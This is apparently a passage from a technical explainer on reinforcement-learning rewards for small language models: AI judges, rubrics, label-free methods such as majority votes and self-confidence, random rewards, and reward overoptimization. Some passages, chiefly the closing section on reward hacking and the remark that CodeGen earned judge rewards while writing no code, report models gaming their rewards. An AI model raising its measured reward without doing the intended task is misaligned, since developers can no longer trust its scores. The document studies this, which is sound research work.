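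When the judge reasoned before giving probabilities, it usually named the better reply in its explanation, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was debatable. Limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 stopped the policy from learning to write extreme replies.

The formulas show why such a tight limit could help. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of log 99, or 4.6, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.4. If two replies start out equally likely and β = 0.1, then under the formula for the best policy, a gap of 0.4 makes the higher-reward reply 58 times as likely as the other. A gap of 4.6 makes it about 10²⁰ times as likely, so the policy would almost never write the other reply, even if the judge had been wrong.

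With too much training, the policy still became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples. Written principles have a practical advantage here, because developers can change the goal by editing a sentence and rerunning the judge, while RLHF would need new human labels.

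The main experiments used a policy with 52 billion parameters, much larger than the small models considered here. A small policy can still learn from the same kind of labels, because a larger model can generate them.

### Rubrics for tasks with no single right answer

A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question, which general principles don't provide. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). For a medical question, an essential criterion might be a warning about a dangerous drug combination. The reference answer only guides the rubric, so a reply can score well without resembling that answer.

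A simple way to compute the reward is to add the weights of the criteria a reply meets, subtract the weights of any pitfalls it falls into, and divide by the highest possible total. The table shows this calculation for two made-up programs, using a rubric that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote for Python solutions to school maths problems. One program only prints the correct number, while the other works through the problem properly but returns the wrong variable at the end.

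| Criterion | Weight | Prints the right number | Returns the wrong variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Valid set-up of the problem | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reasoning before the conclusion | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reliable code | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clear presentation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pitfall: answer typed in without calculation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward | | 9 / 20 = 0.45 | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |

The program with the wrong answer gets the higher reward, although the rubric calls a correct result essential. This may be useful early in training, when a sound approach is worth encouraging. But a weighted sum also lets good style make up for missing something that really is essential, such as a drug warning. A developer can prevent this by giving zero to any reply that fails an essential criterion, but that brings back the sparse rewards of exact match.

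Developers can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. This takes fewer judge calls than checking each criterion separately, but developers can't see which criterion lowered the score.

Rubrics can also supplement answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also cites a study in which combining checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

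### A one-word reward for very small models

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) tested an AI judge on much smaller policies in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their main student models were Galactica (125 million parameters) and CodeGen (350 million). Both learned to solve school maths problems by writing short Python programs, starting with SFT on worked solutions.

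On 7,356 GSM8K problems with known answers, the trainer ran each program and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if the program failed. It also used 385,500 problems from an augmented version of the dataset without looking at their answers. On these, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, read each program without running it and answered the question "does the Python solution correctly solve the problem?" with yes or no. The reward was

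r = σ(u) if σ(u) ≥ a, and 0 otherwise, where u = ( log P(Yes) − log P(No) ) / τ

The temperature τ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's probabilities, and a is a threshold. The team set τ = 1 and a = 0.35 for school maths. At τ = 1, σ(u) simplifies to P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) ).

| P(Yes) | P(No) | σ(u) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0 |

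The remaining probability in each row belongs to other tokens, which the formula ignores. The threshold gives the same reward to every program the judge rates as probably wrong, so the policy doesn't learn from small differences between bad programs. A program with a σ(u) of 0.4 still earns 0.4, even though the judge gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".

Before training, the team compared this reward with other methods on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from SVAMP, another set of school problems. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution by the 125-million-parameter student. The table shows how often each method identified the correct solution and how long it took on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B was the judge in the first three rows.

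| Scoring method | GSM8K | SVAMP | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 88.0% | 93.0% | 49 |
| Rating against a reference solution | 86.5% | 87.5% | 360 |
| Rubric | 74.5% | 82.0% | 152 |
| Classifier with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K solutions | 87.5% | 80.5% | 56 |

On GSM8K, the differences between yes or no, the rating and the classifier are too small to matter with 200 problems. The yes-or-no method's clearest advantages are that it took about a seventh of the rating method's time and needed no reference. The low rubric scores are weak evidence about rubrics in general, because the team used one rubric for all school problems, while *Rubrics as Rewards* uses a separate one for each question, and rubrics add least on maths problems with definite answers.

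### What the judge added

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions after PPO. "Extra problems" are the 385,500 problems without answers, and "collapsed" means that training failed.

| Training | 125 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only, to completion | 25.3% | 23.0% |
| Answer checks | 30.5% | 26.9% |
| Judge alone, same problems | 29.2% | Collapsed |
| Answer checks and judge, same problems | 30.6% | 27.5% |
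| Judge alone, extra problems | 33.1% | Collapsed |
| Answer checks, plus judge on extra problems | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| The same, plus classifier on extra problems | 40.1% | 31.3% |

Adding the judge to the answer checks made almost no difference when the problems stayed the same. The gains came from the extra problems, which the judge could score without known answers. The 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on these problems with an imperfect judge alone than when trained with exact checks on a set one-fiftieth the size. Combining checks with the judge raised accuracy by 4.6 points for the smaller student and 4.1 for the larger one. With GRPO, the smaller student's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.3%.

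On SVAMP, the same combination raised the smaller student from 40.1% to 47.0% but the larger one only from 41.4% to 41.8%. Adding the classifier brought the larger student to 46.6%. The answer checks also kept training stable in both students' GSM8K runs. Without them, CodeGen could earn high rewards from the judge while writing no code.

The method still depended on human labels. SFT used worked solutions, and the classifier that produced some of the largest gains was specific to GSM8K. Comparing results with and without the judge shows that it contributed less than the best overall score suggests.

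Another result needs more caution because the student had practised on close variants of the test questions. Shen and colleagues used 9,233 problems from GSM-Plus as the extra set. GSM-Plus consists of altered versions of GSM8K's test questions, seven for each question in this case. With these problems, the smaller student reached 41.7% with checks and the judge, and 44.7% with the classifier added. Shen and colleagues credit the problems' quality and difficulty, but the student's SVAMP scores in those runs were lower than with the original extra problems, which is consistent with narrow practice.

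The team also tried using the judge to write answers instead of marking them. Qwen3-8B had to answer each extra problem without showing any reasoning, and only 49% of its answers matched the dataset's. The student reached 28.9% when trained on those answers, compared with 33.1% when the same model acted as judge. This is some evidence that checking a solution is easier than finding an answer, but the ban on reasoning put the answer-writing method at a disadvantage. With the dataset's own answers, the student reached 36.0%, so the judge recovered part of the benefit of real answers.

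The benefit was smaller in other settings. A 6.7-billion-parameter student, almost as large as the judge, improved from 69.1% to 70.4% accuracy, which could be due to chance on a test of this size. When the 125-million-parameter model wrote its solutions in ordinary English instead of Python, adding the judge raised its score only from 10.3% to 10.5%.

In a competition maths experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained with a 9-billion-parameter judge supplying part of the reward. It solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems when the judge's score had 90% of the weight in the reward, 11.3% at 50% and 15.4% at 10%. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the judge's weight, so either the best mix is hard to predict or the results vary a lot from run to run.

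### How good and how large a judge must be

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose GRPO compares one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem. With a perfect judge, their advantages are 1 and −1. A judge that ranks 88% of such pairs correctly reverses the advantages in the other 12%, so the average push towards the correct solution is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 times as large as with a perfect judge. Training on more problems can make up for that loss if the errors are random, but not if they always favour the same kind of reply, because every extra problem rewards that kind of reply again.

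The PaLM 2 models show how much a small judge can get wrong. Lee and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with people about which summary was better, and how often it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped.

| Judge | Agreed with people | Chose the same position twice |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

When the Extra-Small judge chose the same position in both orders of a pair, it nearly always chose the second. Yet a policy trained on its labels beat the SFT model in 68% of human comparisons, not significantly different from the 71% for a policy trained on the Large judge's labels. Averaging both orders cancels much of the position bias, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can average out random mistakes. The reward model trained on the Extra-Small judge's labels agreed with people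 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did, although the two were measured on different test sets.

Another comparison suggests that small differences in label quality matter. The team trained two policies on labels from the Large judge, which received a basic prompt for the first policy and a detailed prompt with reasoning for the second. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with the basic prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one, and people preferred the second policy's summaries in 59% of comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the Extra-Small judge, whose labels were much worse but produced a policy nearly as good. Agreement measures only how many labels are wrong, while the effect on the policy also depends on which labels are wrong and whether the errors share a pattern.

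Parameter count is only a rough guide to how well a model judges. On GSM8K pairs with the yes-or-no prompt, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 82% of the time, 6 points below Qwen3-8B. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than Qwen3-8B with both the rating and the rubric. The best way to choose a judge is therefore to test candidates on a few hundred pairs from the actual task, including strange replies the policy might produce later. A program can label maths pairs from known answers, but people have to label pairs that test tact or helpfulness.

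A larger judge also needs more memory during training. At 2 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 16 GB, while the weights, gradients and optimizer data of a 125-million-parameter student take about 2 GB. The finished student runs without the judge, so a phone running it needs memory only for the student.

### The student as its own judge

A policy can also be trained with its own starting model as the judge. Lee and colleagues did this for helpful conversation with an Extra-Small PaLM 2 model, keeping the judge's weights fixed and using its scores directly as the reward. People preferred the trained policy to the starting one in 66% of comparisons.

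A model can improve by training on its own scores because its replies vary in quality. If it writes a helpful reply in one attempt out of five and can usually tell that reply from the others, training can make helpful replies more common. As the judge, it doesn't need to know how to write anything better than its best attempt. But if it can't distinguish a correct medical claim from a plausible false one, training on its scores can't teach it the difference.

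Self-rewarding models repeat this process with an updated judge. Shen and colleagues describe earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2024) in which the model generates its own preference pairs and trains on them with DPO, and the improved model generates the next set. A better judge could provide better training data in each round. However, if the model favors long replies when judging, it will learn to write more of them, and nothing in the loop corrects this bias.

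The smallest students probably can't judge themselves well enough to start this process. The 125-million-parameter Galactica solved only 22% of GSM8K questions after its initial SFT, and its judge was 64 times its size. That study didn't test Galactica as a judge, but even Extra-Small PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that could follow instructions, switched its preferred summary more than half the time when only the order of the summaries changed.

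## Training with few labels or none

An AI judge or the policy itself can score rollouts without new human labels, but studies that claim to need "no labelled data" may be referring to any of five kinds of label, which take different amounts of work to produce.

### Five kinds of label

For SFT, a person or a larger model has to write each example reply in full. Reference answers for an answer check can be as short as one number, and a program can compute them for some tasks. For a preference pair, a person or an AI judge chooses the better of two replies, or a script creates the worse reply by damaging a text. Classifier labels mark single texts as, for example, toxic or harmless. Every method also needs held-out labels, which are answers or judgements kept out of training and used to check whether it worked.

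Four experiments used very few training labels or none. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) trained on a few hundred problems, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained on a single problem. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) based the reward on a vote among the model's own answers, and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) based it on the model's confidence. The table compares them with approaches from earlier sections. A dash means none.

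| Approach | Example replies | Reference answers | Human preference labels | Classifier labels | Held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (InstructGPT, 1.3 to 175 billion parameters) | About 13,000 | – | Comparisons for 33,000 prompts | – | Human comparisons |
| AI preferences (Bai and colleagues, 52 billion) | – | – | 135,296 for helpfulness, none for harm | – | Human comparisons |
| Classifier (Faal and colleagues, 124 million) | – | – | – | About 1.8 million | None; a second classifier scored the output |
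| Answer checks (Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8 billion) | – | 19,968 | – | – | 51,713 answers |
| Few problems (Bauer and colleagues, 4 billion) | – | 100 to 500, computed by a program | – | – | 200 or 500 answers |
| One problem (Wang and colleagues, 1.5 billion) | – | 1, chosen using 1,209 | – | – | 500 answers, plus five other tests |
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues, 1.5 to 32 billion) | – | – | – | – | 500 answers, plus three other tests |
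| Confidence (Zhao and colleagues, 1.5 and 3 billion) | – | – | – | – | 1,819 maths answers, plus other tests |

The figure of 13,000 example replies comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, while Lambert gives about 10,000. All these counts leave out the labels used to train the starting models, and there can be many of those.

The number of held-out labels limits how small a gain an experiment can detect. If a model's true accuracy is p, a test on n questions measures it with a standard error of √( p(1 − p) / n ). At 50% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. With 500 questions it extends about 4.4 points. A developer who trains without labels therefore still needs several hundred labelled test questions to detect a gain of 5 points.

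### A few hundred computed problems

Bauer and colleagues wrote code that generates problems together with their answers, so nobody had to label anything by hand. They used three tasks:

- Counting: take the integers from 1 to 100, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 3, and count what remains (16).
- Graphs: given a list of nodes and connections, find, for example, the largest set of nodes with no connections between them.
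- Spatial reasoning: two particles on a grid move and turn, and the model works out where one is relative to the other.

The researchers generated over 1,500 problems per task and gave each one to ten language models. A problem counted as easy if at least 67% of the models solved it, and as hard if no more than 33% did. For each task, they made training sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems, either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard. The test sets contained problems of every difficulty.

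The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in all 18 runs, using GRPO and a LoRA adapter. Each run took 5 to 12 hours on four data-centre GPUs. Counting and graph problems had eight rollouts each, and spatial reasoning problems had five. The spatial reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The counting and graph rewards added small bonuses and deductions for format and length. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

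| Task and training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

The clearest result is that training on 100 or 200 problems was enough to double accuracy on the spatial task. The team's main claim is that mixing difficulties makes training up to five times as sample-efficient, because 100 mixed counting problems matched 500 easy ones. But with 200 test questions, the 40.0% from 200 easy problems can't be reliably distinguished from 44.2%, so the true factor could be only two. On the spatial task, 100 mixed problems did as well as 200 easy ones, and on graphs the easy sets did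 better at every size. The best mixed set didn't beat the best easy set on any task, so mixing at most reduced the number of training problems needed.

The drop to 21.9% with 100 easy counting problems came from a run that broke down. Its validation score peaked halfway through training and then fell sharply, while the gradients grew to more than 850 times their usual size. The run with 100 mixed problems stayed stable, and the team suggests that variety can make up for a small training set. But they trained each configuration only once, so the breakdown could also have been bad luck. The accuracies for the mixed counting sets are also 5 to 7 points higher in the paper's text than in its results table.

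More data sometimes lowered accuracy, probably because the number of training steps was fixed. A set of 500 problems gets a fifth as many passes as a set of 100, and the runs on mixed counting problems were still improving when they stopped. On graph problems, the main obstacle was the 2,048-token limit on replies. Between 59% and 73% of rollouts produced no answer that the program could read, often because the model ran out of tokens. The mixed sets contained larger graphs, which made this worse.

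### Training on one problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. One problem they used asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is calculating the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the dataset gives 12.8. Before this training, the model could usually do every step except the last. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7, 6.3% were 12.8, and the rest included 4, 10.95 and 13.

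One problem can provide a lot of training signal because the policy samples a different reply each time. The team filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight replies to each, or 1,024 per step. If 6.3% of replies match the reference answer, about 52 of the 128 groups (41%) contain at least one match and so produce a gradient in the first step. The successful replies differ in wording, order of steps and arithmetic, and training strengthens whatever they have in common. Much of that, such as working step by step and finishing with a boxed answer, applies to other problems.

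Training on a single problem about a sail raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a single geometry problem raised it to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. The model solved its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. It could keep learning because it still made occasional mistakes. If 99% of rollouts are right, about 10 of the 128 groups of eight contain an error, and GRPO gives a lone error in a group an advantage of −2.65. The team also added a bonus for varied token choices, which kept producing such errors. By step 1,860, the model's reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its replies to test questions remained readable.

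This method saves labels but not computation. Its 1,860 steps, at 1,024 rollouts each, come to 1.9 million rollouts. The team also needed more labels than the one in the training set. To choose the training problem, they first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's success rate varied. They then used test scores to choose which checkpoint to report. Most of the other problems they tried individually raised MATH-500 accuracy by about 30 points, so the ranking mattered less than one might expect. The two clear failures were a problem with a wrong reference answer and one that was too hard.

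Most of the gain came from fixing the form of the replies. Before training, only 60% of the model's replies to MATH-500 contained a boxed answer, and about 40% ended in repetition. Rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.4%, which accounts for 29 of the 37 points gained with the sail problem. Rewarding correct answers added the other 7 points or so. Across six maths tests, it accounted for a larger share of the average gain, 6 points out of 17.

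Prompting alone produced much of the same improvement. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter version's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. One problem contains almost no new mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these questions.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) showed that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one.

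### A vote among the model's own answers

Zuo and colleagues' method, TTRL, uses no reference answers. The policy answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that label and 0 otherwise. To save compute, GRPO trains on only 32 of the 64 rollouts.

A smaller example uses votes of eight rollouts on a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents is a tempting wrong answer. The table shows one vote in which the majority is right and one in which the most common answer is wrong.

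| Vote | Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 cents | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Right | 10 cents | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Right | 55 cents | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | 10 cents | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 5 cents | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 55 cents | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the vote is right, every rollout gets the same reward it would get from a reference answer. Training on a wrong vote makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of "10 cents" by 1.5 and the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion.

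| Rounds | "10 cents" | "5 cents" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 88% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 98% | 1.3% |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.98 while accuracy falls to near zero, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well. Once all eight rollouts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

Taking a vote over more sampled answers helps only if the right answer is the policy's most common one. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A vote over eight samples, with ties broken at random, is right 71% of the time, and a vote over 64 is right 95% of the time. If the policy instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 60%, the vote over eight is right 29% of the time and the vote over 64 only 5%.

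Zuo and colleagues trained the model on each test's questions without the answers, then scored it on the same questions. The table shows accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 32.7 → 73.0 | 7.7 → 15.8 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 46.7 → 83.4 | 12.9 → 40.2 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
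| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 43.9 → 61.6 | 6.0 → 13.3 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.6 → 63.7 | 4.6 → 10.0 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as well as it did when trained on the true answers to the same questions. It also improved on tests whose questions it hadn't trained on. The trained models did better in a single attempt than the original models did by majority vote, so training did more than teach them to copy the original models' majority answers.

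The method worked on AIME even though only 37% of the labels the 7-billion-parameter model first chose by vote were right. Zuo and colleagues explain this by noting that 92% of the rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. But the 92% figure overstates how good the rewards were, because when the label is wrong, every rollout that earns a 1 is wrong. Scattered errors limit the damage because few rollouts match the wrong label. GPQA offers a choice of four answers, so errors can't scatter as widely, which may be one reason the gains there were small.

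Training helped less on harder questions. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 17 at the hardest. Some AIME runs failed because the sampling temperature or batch size was unsuitable.

Several papers try to make the vote more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same spiral, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gains more votes, and uses an external tool to check answers before they count. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information, since a 33-to-31 result and a unanimous one produce the same label. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have documented collapse in this kind of training but still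 lack a formal account of when the model's own labels can be trusted.

### The model's confidence as the reward

A vote requires answers that a program can compare, and two condolence messages will almost never match. Zhao and colleagues instead reward the policy for being confident while it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the policy's next-token probabilities:

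C(y) = −( 1 / (n · V) ) · Σ log( V · π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The sum covers every position t in the reply and every token v in the vocabulary, where n is the length of the reply and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position scores 0 if each token has a probability of 25%, 0.43 if the probabilities are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 2.08 if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The score doesn't depend on whether the likely token is correct.

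The team trained two Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 maths problems using GRPO, with seven rollouts per problem. The table compares the confidence reward with two others, one based on checking reference answers and one based on a vote. LiveCodeBench tests programming, which was not part of the training in any of these runs.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0% |
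| Answer checks | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| Confidence | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer checks | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding a model's own confidence worked slightly less well than checking its answers in maths, but better in programming. Zhao and colleagues think confidence transfers better because it rewards the whole reply instead of only the final answer. The smaller model's rise from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths needs a different explanation. Before training it wrote mostly repetitive text, and a model can't improve that much by learning arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must have learned to write out solutions that it could already find.

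A confidence reward can work only as long as the model's confident answers tend to be correct. A model that confidently repeats a common misconception gets a high score, as it would under a majority vote over its own answers. The reward can also score a condolence message, but it favors predictable messages, which aren't necessarily tactful.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward mattered by replacing it with useless rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the gain on MATH-500.

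| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Correct answer to one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

On this model and test, a random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and a majority-vote reward beat the random one by less than 6 points.

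This is surprising because a random reward is as likely to give a reply a positive advantage as a negative one, so the average push on it should be zero. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, clipping blocks further pushes up but still allows pushes down. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, so small random changes often trigger it. A token at 90% can't reach its limit of 108%, so clipping never blocks pushes up on it. Over many updates, likely tokens become more likely, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning by writing code, and its answers are more often correct when it does so.

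Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the model had seen the test questions in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5's internals and argues that random rewards trigger memorised answers. But it counts as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. A model that stopped rambling would also start getting such questions right.

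Low starting scores probably inflate the reported gains as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised ones, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few examples in its prompt. The sail problem result supports their argument, since putting one example in the prompt produced most of the improvement that training did.

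These explanations are compatible, and they all imply that a higher score doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. The improvement can still be useful, for example if the model now finishes its answers. But a better prompt or a format reward could produce the same benefit, and the improvement is unlikely to continue once the model is fully using its existing skills. Training the same model with a random reward is a simple way to measure this part of the gain.

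A wrong label does more harm when the model can learn to produce it. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, which the model sometimes guessed, accuracy on MATH-500 reached only 57.0%, compared with 64.4% when they used a large arbitrary number that the model never guessed. A wrong majority vote always produces the more harmful kind of label, because the label is an answer the model already gives.

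### Results on other models

According to Shao and colleagues, spurious rewards that help Qwen models often don't help Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Gains from voting on Llama models are therefore stronger evidence for voting than the larger gains on Qwen. Training on one problem appears to help Llama less than Qwen. Training on the sail problem alone raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, compared with 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems.

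*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared model families using 8 to 2,048 randomly chosen problems, incorrect rewards, and rewards that the model generated itself. The results depended on the models' earlier training in the subject. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside the network and similarly reports that training with answer checks changed which outputs the model favoured but not how it represented arithmetic errors. For a small model that lacks a skill, more pretraining or distillation is therefore likely to help more than a better label-free reward.

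## How models exploit a faulty reward

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without achieving what the developer meant it to measure. Three faults make it possible. First, the scorer may be wrong, as when a toxicity classifier rates a politely worded insult as non-toxic. Second, the scorer may be right but the reward may give weight to the wrong things. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model put the required keywords in bold, and the program counted them correctly, but the model never solved the maths problem. Third, the formula may be sound but the code that computes it may have a bug.

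### A bug that flipped the sign

Ziegler and colleagues ran into a coding fault during their GPT-2 experiments. While restructuring their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy earned most for the text that labellers liked least. A flipped reward would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. In effect, the policy maximised

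−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only after training had finished.

The reward model was working, and a more accurate one would have made the output worse. A developer can easily catch this fault before training starts by computing the final reward for one good reply and one bad reply. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that when labellers rate the policy's latest output during training, any of them should be able to halt the run. They modelled this safeguard on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line.

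### True quality rises, then falls

A faulty scorer is hard to catch because it is right most of the time. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of replies throughout training, and collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labeled the higher-scoring reply in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy on a smaller model's score, using PPO without a KL penalty, and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

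The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · d. The table uses made-up values, with α at 0.6 in both columns.

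| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 2.22 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 2.87 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 3.01 (peak) |

Cutting β by a quarter doubles the best quality the policy can reach. Gao and colleagues found that as the reward model grew, β fell steadily while α stayed about the same. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same labels gave none.

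Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes, but it gives no reason to think a small policy is less prone to exploit its reward.

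The team found this formula by fitting several forms to data, and it probably fails near the start, where its slope would be infinite. They tested a related formula, d · (α − β · d), more rigorously. It describes best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

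Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in true quality mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training pairs, the reward model learns to score length highly, and it continues to do so after the answers have become too long. Simple noise in the score can't explain the drop. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score and never falls.

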